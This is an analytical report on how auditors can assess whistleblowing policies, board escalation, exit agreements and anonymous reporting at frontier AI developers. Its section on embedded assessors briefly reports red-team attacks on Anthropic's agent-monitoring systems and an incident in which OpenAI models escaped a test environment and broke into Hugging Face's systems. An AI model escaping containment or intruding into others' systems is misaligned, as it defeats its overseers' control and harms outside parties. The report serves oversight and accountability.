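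### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

The most detailed outside scores come from the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. It rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items drawn from ISO 37002, the EU directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, with some additions specific to AI. A company got 0 on any item for which there was no information. The items fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group averages.

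| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Policy on RSP breaches |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Google's code of conduct |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | General policy, including safety concerns |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Code of conduct and harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Brief statement |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
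| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | Brief statement |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |

A panel of seven experts uses these numbers and three other indicators, including how each company has treated people who spoke up, to award a letter grade for governance and accountability. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C minus and Meta a D plus.

xAI trails the leaders by a meaningful margin, but a few checks against the evidence show that the differences among the top three are too small to make their order meaningful.

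The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. OpenAI had said in the survey that its policy meets such deadlines, and it does for reports of misconduct. But an auditor assessing how OpenAI handles safety concerns would have to give 0 on both items, which would lower its overall score from 5.4 to 4.6.

Another error lowered OpenAI's score instead of raising it. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, down from 10 in the previous edition, although its policy describes a hotline that lets Compliance write to an anonymous reporter without learning who they are. The institute may have applied a stricter test this time. Restoring the 10 and removing the marks for deadlines would give OpenAI about 4.8.

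Google's average for AI-specific protections is listed as 9, the same as in the previous edition, but all four scores in that group are 10. With an average of 10, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, and it would rank first. Google also told the Future of Life Institute that its policy hadn't changed since the year before, but 11 of its 29 scores changed. The rise in its overall score from 4.9 to 5.6 therefore reflects a new reading of the evidence more than any change at Google.

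Much of that evidence is private. Google and Meta earned many of their points through survey answers about policies that outsiders can't read. Meta received 10 points for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework because it ticked the relevant survey box, although it also said it was still developing the specific procedure for such reports. An auditor with access to the company can ask for the policies and check each survey answer against them.

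The group of four items on AI-specific provisions and the group of eight on reporting channels each count for a fifth of the total score, so one AI-specific item counts as much as two items about channels. Someone who cares most about speed would want different weights, because the two deadlines together make up only 8% of the score.

Nearly every company failed on system governance, which covers effectiveness metrics, record-keeping, secure documentation, training and independent certification. Meta scored 10 for training, and all other scores in this group were 0. This looks too harsh for Anthropic, which had promised reviews and hotline tests, though it hadn't published any results. The institute asks for certification of the whistleblowing system, but ISO 37002 doesn't provide for it, so a company would have to find another scheme.

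### What other reviewers found

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. When it checked the revised policy, it found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI said it had started revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so AIWI can't attribute all of the changes to them.

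The review used Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU directive. Its expert reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group that wrote ISO 37002. AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers, while the Future of Life Institute scored it below Anthropic's and Google's. They measured somewhat different things, since AIWI looked at what companies had published and the institute also counted their answers to its survey.

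AIWI found several SB 53 duties missing from the policy, including monthly updates to reporters and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may carry them out anyway, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions it. But an employee who has read only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update or notice if none arrives. Another gap AIWI listed was the lack of a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having such a process after OpenAI said staff could report to a board member or committee, but the published list of channels doesn't include the board.

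AIWI praised OpenAI's new deadlines without mentioning that they cover only misconduct, so two careful outside reviews missed the limit that matters most for safety concerns. The policy's headings make this limit easy to overlook. An auditor should read a policy once for each type of concern, following only the steps that apply to it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, based OpenAI's 25% score for speak-up culture on the company's published safety framework, so that low score doesn't contradict a middling one from the Future of Life Institute.

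All these comparisons are among AI developers, which is a low bar. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on their cases. No frontier developer does so regularly, though Anthropic has released some information about the use of its channel in a review with the evaluator METR.

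### What a good score leaves out

A score of this kind is based on a document, or on a company's account of one. It is partial evidence of design effectiveness but not evidence of operating effectiveness. The Future of Life Institute therefore rates each company's track record separately. It judged that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director undermined the company's reasonable policy scores.

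A well-written policy can fail because of small administrative practices. A former employee of an AI developer told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone had taken part in training on how to report internally. If so, an employee planning to report their manager would have had to alert that manager first. An auditor could find this problem by asking who receives the attendance list, but not by reading the policy alone.

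A channel may also work better than its written procedure suggests. OpenAI's Compliance team, for example, may acknowledge every safety concern the same afternoon. The auditor can find out by requesting the records that should exist for each promise and each gap. For OpenAI, these are the dates when reports arrived and Compliance replied, listed separately for misconduct and safety concerns, and the names of the experts consulted. For Anthropic, they are the quarterly papers the board received, the results of the hotline tests, and any notes of informal inquiries that never became reports.

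## Checking the route to the board

Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on staff reports, and OpenAI's Compliance team decides which safety concerns go to a board committee. At both companies, an employee's concern normally passes through someone who works for management before it reaches the directors. An auditor has to find out what that person can withhold, because only the directors can readily overrule a chief executive. US law has dealt with a similar problem in accounting since 2002.

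### The accounting precedent

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay gave the matter to Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the deals she was worried about. The firm advised that Enron didn't need a wider investigation, and Enron was bankrupt by December. At the telecoms company WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, went to the chair of the board's audit committee in June 2002, after the chief financial officer asked her to postpone her audit. WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting that same month.

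Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The procedures must let employees raise concerns about questionable accounting confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent directors, who can't take consulting fees from the company. They can hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense, and they appoint the outside auditor, who reports directly to them.

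The law professor Richard Moberly argued in 2006 that a direct route to the board keeps executives from blocking or filtering what staff report. Whether it does depends on how the committee runs the route. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces section 301, left the details to each committee, so a committee can let a company lawyer open the complaints and pass on only those that look serious. Management may then end up filtering complaints, even though section 301 gives it no right to do so.

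### Whether staff used these procedures

Companies rarely publish the complaints that reach their audit committees, and researchers have studied these complaints far less than corporate hotlines in general. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collected 1,921 fraud cases for its 2024 global study. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and external audits uncovered 3%. About half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a fifth of all the cases. But most of the cases involved theft, and only about 5% involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that prompted Congress to act. The study also included many organisations that section 301 doesn't cover.

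Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied listed US companies using records from NAVEX, Anthropic's hotline provider. Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Reports may let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

Anonymous channels may also discourage open reporting. In an experiment with business students, Steven Kaplan and Joseph Schultz (2007) found that offering an anonymous channel made people less willing to use non-anonymous ones. Losing open reports could be a real problem for technical warnings, because the people who raise them often have to answer questions.

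This evidence suggests that employees know things outside auditors miss, and that many will report them if they have a channel for doing so. It doesn't show how often section 301 procedures have stopped a fraud like Enron's.

### What carries over to AI safety

An AI developer could copy most of section 301 now by having its independent directors take responsibility for the safety concerns channel, receive reports directly and pay for their own experts. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, go further and propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Such a committee would still depend on management for information unless staff could write to it.

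Directors can judge accounting complaints more easily than safety complaints. An audit committee can compare a disputed figure with agreed accounting rules and ask the outside auditor about it. There are no equally settled rules on how hard a tester must try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Outside scrutiny of AI safety is also newer, although *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

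Listed companies must also disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, but no equivalent rule covers AI safety expertise. OpenAI is better placed than most developers. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026. Directors without this background can hire advisers, and an auditor should ask whether they ever have.

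Section 301 doesn't help with most safety concerns, because it covers only accounting and auditing. It gives employees a legal right to an anonymous procedure, set up by independent directors, for reporting that the company may have hidden a loss, but not for reporting that it may have hidden a failed safety test.

### Anthropic as a listed company

That difference now matters at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, describes it as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors, but not from having an audit committee. Anthropic therefore needs a section 301 procedure for accounting complaints.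 A newly listed company has a year to make every member of the committee independent, so an auditor should check who sits on it now.

Safety falls to a different group of directors. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. The prospectus also describes the Frontier Red Team, which analyses before each release whether a model could help cyberattackers. Section 301 doesn't require the safety committee to take complaints. An auditor should read the committee's charter to see whether it can receive reports directly, question staff without managers present and hire its own advisers.

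Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. The board can act without one, since Delaware law already gives directors authority over the company's business. But if nobody has to bring them a decision, they can intervene only if they hear about it in time.

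OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the directors on its Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, but the chief executive or a delegate decides first whether to release it. The committee's power is of little use if Compliance withholds a concern from it until after the release.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

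Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, as is OpenAI's commercial company. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. Shareholders can sue directors who never tried to set up a reporting system, or who had one and consciously ignored its warnings. These suits rarely succeed, because shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

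In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board minutes didn't show that directors had heard about them. Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court held that this didn't show the directors had tried to oversee food safety themselves.

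In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. It let a shareholder suit proceed because the board allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss the subject regularly and had no process requiring managers to report on it. The shareholders also alleged that employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board. The case settled for $237.5 million, without an admission of wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation-safety experience and to create an ombudsperson's office for some of its staff.

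Both rulings only allowed the suits to continue, so neither court decided whether the allegations were true. It is also uncertain how far they apply to AI. The risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is surely as central to an AI developer as the risk of listeria is to an ice-cream maker, but food and aircraft makers were already subject to detailed safety law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, although its full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. One reason was that the company hadn't broken any law. SB 53 makes this defence harder for a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework, since doing so is now illegal in California.

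The same court ruled in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also have a duty to report upward any warning signs within their area of responsibility. A head of safety who withheld a serious warning could therefore risk personal liability.

The legal duty is a low standard for an audit, because a board that tried in good faith to set up a reporting system would probably meet the duty even if the system lost half of all staff reports.

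### Testing what directors receive

The auditor can begin by listing everyone who may contact an independent director without asking management, and then look for evidence that they have done so. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors and with the outside auditor. An AI developer's safety committee could meet separately with the heads of evaluation and security. If a company advertises an email address for its directors, the auditor should check who has access to the mailbox, because a company secretary or lawyer often reads messages to the board first.

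Next, the auditor checks the summary of the quarter's concerns. Most directors read these few pages rather than the concerns themselves, though SB 53 requires large developers to share the actual reports. The summary's editing history should show who drafted it, who changed it and whether any of them were responsible for the release in question. An executive can reasonably correct a factual mistake or add a reply, but not delete a researcher's recommendation to delay the release, even if the executive thinks it is foolish.

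The auditor has to start from the intake log, because the board papers list only what got through. For each concern, the auditor compares the original with whatever directors received and checks whether it preserves how severe the harm could be, how sure the author was, what the author wanted done, and the date by which someone had to decide. A partial account can mislead directors, as happened at Wells Fargo. Its managers gave a board committee a figure of 230 dismissals over improper sales practices in 2015. The directors learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people only from its settlements with the authorities in September 2016.

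It is best to read every safety concern, since there are usually few. Suppose a company received 60 in a year and kept three serious ones from its directors. An auditor who read a random sample of 20 would miss all three about 29% of the time.

The minutes should show what directors asked, who answered and whether the answer came before the release. Lawyers often advise companies to keep minutes short, so directors may have discussed a concern that the minutes don't mention. But the omission counts against the company in court, as it did for Blue Bell, and an auditor should follow it up by interviewing the directors separately. The auditor could ask each of them, "What was the most serious safety concern you heard about last year, and what did you ask?" A director who only skimmed the summary will struggle to answer. If management went ahead despite an objection, there should be a record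 of that decision from before the release. Sharma proposes recording, also before the release, who overrode a pause and why.

### When the concern is about the chief executive

After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, any auditor should separately test how a developer would handle a report about its own chief executive. Suppose an employee reports that the chief executive told directors a safety review was complete when it wasn't. The auditor walks through the procedure with the people who would carry it out, asking who would open the report, who would choose and pay the investigator, who would see the findings and who would vote on them. None of these people should be the chief executive or anyone whose pay or promotion the chief executive controls.

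Under OpenAI's misconduct policy, Compliance may notify the audit committee of serious allegations. The investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. A chief executive's only manager is the board, so the procedure should require that findings about the chief executive go to independent directors. It should also cover Compliance's role, because Compliance runs the anonymous hotline and, in such a case, works for the person accused.

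Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. An employee with a complaint about either of them would probably want to write to a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect four of the seven directors. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant by October 2026. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

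Anthropic revised its structure for the share sale, so an auditor needs to check whether the company has filled the seat, whether the tie-break still applies and whether an accused director has to leave the room. Concerns could also go to the trustees, because they have no financial stake in the company and can remove the directors they elect. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

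### Escalation by embedded assessors

Outside assessors working inside a developer could give directors information that doesn't depend on management. In March 2026 a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The assessors couldn't query the model involved. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting assessors with access like an employee's.

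*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends sending findings to a senior safety employee before the board and making that employee formally accountable for reviewing them. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information from these, but not unfavourable findings, and would publish its plan for responding.

Reporting first to a safety executive makes sense for a fault that engineers can fix in an afternoon. A serious finding reported this way may go no further, as happened at Marshall, where project managers never passed Thiokol's objection up the launch chain. The assessors could avoid this by sending serious findings to the executive and the independent directors on the same day.

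Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act already sets a stricter procedure for financial auditors. An auditor who finds a likely illegal act at a listed company must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act is material and senior management doesn't deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must send the SEC its own report within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

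An AI version would need a government body able to receive the report and an agreed list of findings that trigger each step. Until a law establishes both, the assessors' rights depend on their contract with the developer. An auditor of the escalation path should check whether that contract lets the assessors contact board members directly, and whether the developer can end the assessment after they do.

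## Reviewing employment and exit agreements

Employees at AI developers sign contracts when they join, when they receive equity and often when they leave. The terms can discourage them from reporting a safety concern even if every internal channel works, so an auditor has to read the contracts as well as the reporting policy. People who leave after a disagreement are some of the best witnesses to how a company handled a warning, but an exit agreement may stop them from talking to the auditor.

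### How an unused clause deters

A clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested (already earned) equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel it if they went to a regulator. Their expected loss from reporting is $100,000, and they usually have nothing to gain. If the agreement itself is secret, they also can't ask former colleagues how seriously to take the clause.

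The SEC can find that such a clause breaks its rules even if the company has never enforced it. Its Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting its staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) describes agreements that about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed to receive severance pay. The agreements let them complain to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced this term or an employee had kept quiet because of it. It still found a violation, and Foot Locker paid $148,000 without admitting the findings.

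Direct evidence that agreements deter reporting is rare, because people who decide not to report seldom tell anyone. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) describes one case, in which a former employee of the investment firm at first held back from contacting the SEC because of the confidentiality terms they had signed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, from at least 2017 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or otherwise harm its finances or reputation. It threatened to take back the vested equity of anyone who refused, or to stop them selling it. Those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any such harm they later caused. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a May 2024 Vox report that they were also forbidden to acknowledge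 that the agreement existed.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. By refusing to sign, he put at risk equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus*.

In response to the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published papers dated 10 April 2023 for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. The papers gave the holding company sweeping powers over that equity and carried Altman's signature, as Business Insider reported. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. An auditor would learn more by asking who drafted the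 provision, who approved it and whether anyone objected.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to Quartz, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses unless they were mutual. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Mowshowitz doubted in *OpenAI Fallout* that every former employee had received the message.

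A mutual non-disparagement clause stops the employee and the company from criticising each other. Senior people who negotiate their departures are probably more likely to have one, and they may know the most about past decisions, so an auditor should ask OpenAI who is still bound. A promise not to cancel equity doesn't guarantee a chance to sell it, since staff of a private company can usually sell only when the company lets them.

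In a letter to the SEC dated 1 July 2024, obtained by The Washington Post (2024), whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. They said its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and barred them from accepting whistleblower awards, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). The changes OpenAI had announced in May covered criticism and equity, so they wouldn't have fixed these terms. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that the letter asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to comply. Senator Grassley (2024), who later proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman in August that the agreements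 might be stifling protected reports.

OpenAI insisted that its policy was never meant to bar reports to regulators, according to Transformer, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. By May 2026 the SEC had announced no settlement with OpenAI over the agreements. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes that month's Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025. The SEC normally makes no announcement when it drops an investigation, so its silence neither clears OpenAI nor confirms the allegations.

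### Agreements at other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never linked them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June and would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could disclose that they had signed such terms. An auditor who read only the company's US employment contracts would have missed these terms.

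Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former policy director, to stop her promoting a critical memoir she published in 2025. Meta disputes the book's claims. Much less is public about agreements at Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Clauses to look for

| Clause | How it can stop a report | What the auditor should want to see |
|---|---|---|
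| Non-disparagement | Even an accurate warning may harm the company's reputation | No such clause, or an exception for safety concerns |
| Confidentiality with no exception for authorities | Staff need permission to show a regulator evidence | Freedom to report voluntarily, with documents |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Nobody can compare terms or get a colleague's advice | Freedom to disclose the terms |
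| Advance notice to the company | The company learns who is reporting, and about what | No duty to tell the company |
| Waiver of awards | The reporter gives up money that might offset a lost career | The right to keep any award |
| Forced arbitration | A retaliation claim stays private, so colleagues never hear of it | The right to take retaliation claims to court |
| Equity the company can cancel or bar from sale | Speaking up could cost the reporter most of their savings | Vested equity that is safe, with equal access to share sales |
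| A statement that the employee has filed no complaints | Someone who has reported must lie, reveal it or lose the payment | No such statement |

An exception elsewhere in the contract may not fix a bad clause. The investment firm Two Sigma made departing staff state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The SEC charged the firm even though the agreement also contained protective language, according to National Law Review's *SEC Charges Two Sigma*.

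Forced arbitration is still lawful for most employment disputes in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans it for retaliation claims under the Act, and the federal AI whistleblower proposals would do the same for AI staff, as Sayidali and colleagues explain.

### The legal yardsticks

Rule 21F-17 applies to both private and listed companies. The SEC (2023) fined the privately held energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards. In September 2024, seven companies agreed to pay a total of more than $3 million for similar waivers. Two had also restricted what consultants could tell authorities. *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (Lin, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) warns that the lawyers who review consulting agreements often don't handle employment contracts and may not know the rule.

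Fines can be larger, as when D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

Critics think most penalties are too small to matter. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* points out that the security company Brink's paid $400,000 for terms in at least 10,000 contracts, or at most $40 per contract. Foot Locker's penalty was about $1,000 per agreement. A large AI developer would hardly notice penalties of this size, so an auditor shouldn't assume that fear of a fine has made the developer check its contracts.

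The SEC's rule covers only reports about securities law, which leaves out most safety concerns. But a clause that blocks every voluntary report to the government also blocks reports to the SEC. An auditor can therefore check a general confidentiality clause against the rule, even if staff's concerns have nothing to do with securities law.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must explain this immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in any confidentiality agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant that was signed or updated since the Act took effect. An employer that leaves out the notice can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from the person who should have received it. The auditor can check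 for the notice in minutes. However, the immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

California's Government Code section 12964.5 also restricts agreements that stop staff from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. It requires employers to tell people offered a separation agreement that they may consult a lawyer, and to give them at least five business days to do so. Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025) describes AB 692, which voids certain contracts signed since January 2026 that could discourage workers from leaving. These include many that require workers to repay their employer if they quit.

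In SB 53, the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the right authority. The SEC's rule against "impeding" is broader because it also covers terms that discourage a report without preventing it, such as an award waiver. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so its effect on an exit agreement after the person has left is uncertain.

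The EU whistleblower directive requires national laws to prevent any agreement, including an arbitration clause, from waiving or limiting whistleblowers' rights under the directive. British law also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. Void clauses can still scare staff out of raising concerns if they don't know the clauses are unenforceable.

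### One clause, before and after

D. E. Shaw's employment contracts once contained a confidentiality clause that, in simplified form, amounted to this:

> The Employee will not give Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company unless the Company agrees in writing or the law requires it.

An employee who may disclose confidential information only when "the law requires it" can answer a subpoena but can't volunteer anything. A regulator that doesn't know about a problem has no reason to send a subpoena. In 2019 the firm added an exception that let staff give regulators confidential information, including documents, about possible violations without telling the firm.

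That exception would suit an investment firm, but an AI researcher may want to report a danger that breaks no law. An adequate version for an AI developer could add:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement or policy stops the Employee from voluntarily telling a government authority, the Company's independent directors or the Employee's own lawyer about a possible violation of law or about what the Employee reasonably believes is a serious danger to the public. The Employee may include Confidential Information, need not tell the Company, and may keep any award.

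The reference to "any other agreement" keeps a later exit agreement from quietly removing the right. Because the company consents to the disclosure in advance, the clause also helps staff report dangers that break no law, which the immunity for trade secrets doesn't cover. The company would still need to add the notice about that immunity.

D. E. Shaw's exception did not cover legally privileged documents, and an AI developer can reasonably exclude them too. The auditor should then check that the developer hasn't labelled ordinary safety evaluations as legal advice.

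### What a developer may keep secret

AI developers have good reasons for strict confidentiality. A competitor could copy a training method, a developer cannot take back stolen model weights, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Transformer reports that executives also fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Some companies have dismissed people for their handling of information.

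Under the exception above, staff are still banned from telling competitors, journalists and the public. For the most dangerous details, a developer can tell staff how to reach officials with secure systems, as long as staff don't need permission to use those systems.

Non-disparagement clauses protect reputation more than secrets. A company settling a lawsuit may reasonably pay for both sides to stop arguing in public, though it can still exempt safety concerns. Requiring someone to promise silence to keep their vested equity is much harder to justify. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to claw back the equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

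### Carrying out the review

The auditor should first collect every template and side letter, sorted by year and country. These include offer letters, equity plans, share-sale documents, severance agreements and contracts with consultants and staffing agencies. Legal departments don't always know about every version. Foot Locker began removing its waiver of whistleblower awards in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates and kept using them until June. The auditor can find missing versions by picking a few former employees from each year's payroll and asking for everything they signed.

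Templates also don't show what people negotiated individually, so the auditor needs signed agreements. The auditor should ideally read every agreement signed by people who left safety teams or had raised a concern, plus a random sample of the rest. If 5% of the remaining leavers had a restrictive side letter, a random sample of 30 would include none of these letters about 21% of the time. Searching every signed agreement for words such as "disparage", "award" and "notify" would catch more, although scanned copies may need checking by hand.

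Next, the auditor compares the agreements with the company's policy. In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that no agreement stopped them from going to regulators, and updated its policies to match. But it didn't change its employment contracts until 2019 or its exit release until 2023. About 400 departing employees signed that release between 2011 and 2023, some of them to receive deferred pay worth millions of dollars. An auditor who read only the policies would have thought the firm had solved the problem in 2017.

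People who signed the old terms also need to know about any change. Monolith notified its former employees, and D. E. Shaw began sending letters in September 2023. The SEC's order doesn't list any letters to people who had left before the 2017 email, so some of them may still have thought the old terms applied. The auditor should compare the company's mailing list with its list of signatories, and check for messages that bounced or went to closed work accounts.

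The auditor should then ask a few former employees what they think they are allowed to say, and to whom. The company must first confirm in writing that they are free to talk to the auditor, because the agreements under review may forbid it.

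## Testing whether anonymous reports can be traced to their authors

An employee who trusts neither their contract nor the reporting policy can still report anonymously, as long as the company can't identify them. OpenAI tells staff it has "no way to access the metadata" behind an anonymous hotline report, and Anthropic offers anonymous reporting through NAVEX. Even if both hotlines work as promised, metadata is only one of several ways to identify an author.

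A report's anonymity set is the group of people who could plausibly have written it. If only three people knew the fact in the report, there are three suspects even if the hotline records nothing about its users.

### Records on company systems

OpenAI's assurance covers what the hotline records but doesn't extend to the company's own laptops and network. Security software on a work laptop can log every site the laptop contacts. Encryption hides what an employee types but usually not which site they visit. If a report arrives at 2:07 pm and only one laptop contacted the hotline that afternoon, the log probably identifies the author. An auditor can test this by opening the hotline from a work laptop, then from a personal phone on mobile data, and asking the security team to find both visits.

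Single sign-on, which gives staff one company login for many services, ties a visit to a named person. A hotline shouldn't require it, but an internal page that links to the hotline might. One link in OpenAI's policy looks like an internal shortcut, and the servers behind such shortcuts can often record who clicked. The policy also gives the hotline's public address, and opening that from home is safer.

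Attachments can also identify the person reporting. A word-processor file often contains its author's name, and the log of a model evaluation may include the username of whoever ran it. The auditor can upload sample files and check whether the provider removes these details before a handler sees them. Even with these details removed, the company's access records can narrow the search to two people if only they opened the document. OpenAI's hotline also accepts spoken reports, so the auditor should check whether handlers hear the original voice, hear an altered one, or only read a transcript.

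The auditor should ask the hotline provider directly whether it keeps the network addresses of people who file reports, how long it keeps them, and whether its contract lets the company ask for them.

Companies can also trace a report by searching their records for the facts in it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites an article in The Information, based on one source, about how OpenAI investigates leaks to the press. Its security team gives a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels containing the leaked facts and lists who had access to them. It isn't clear whether this has caught anyone, and OpenAI has not been reported to use it on hotline submissions. But a tool like this would work just as well on a hotline submission, so an auditor should ask who can use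 it and whether it logs each search.

### When only a few people knew

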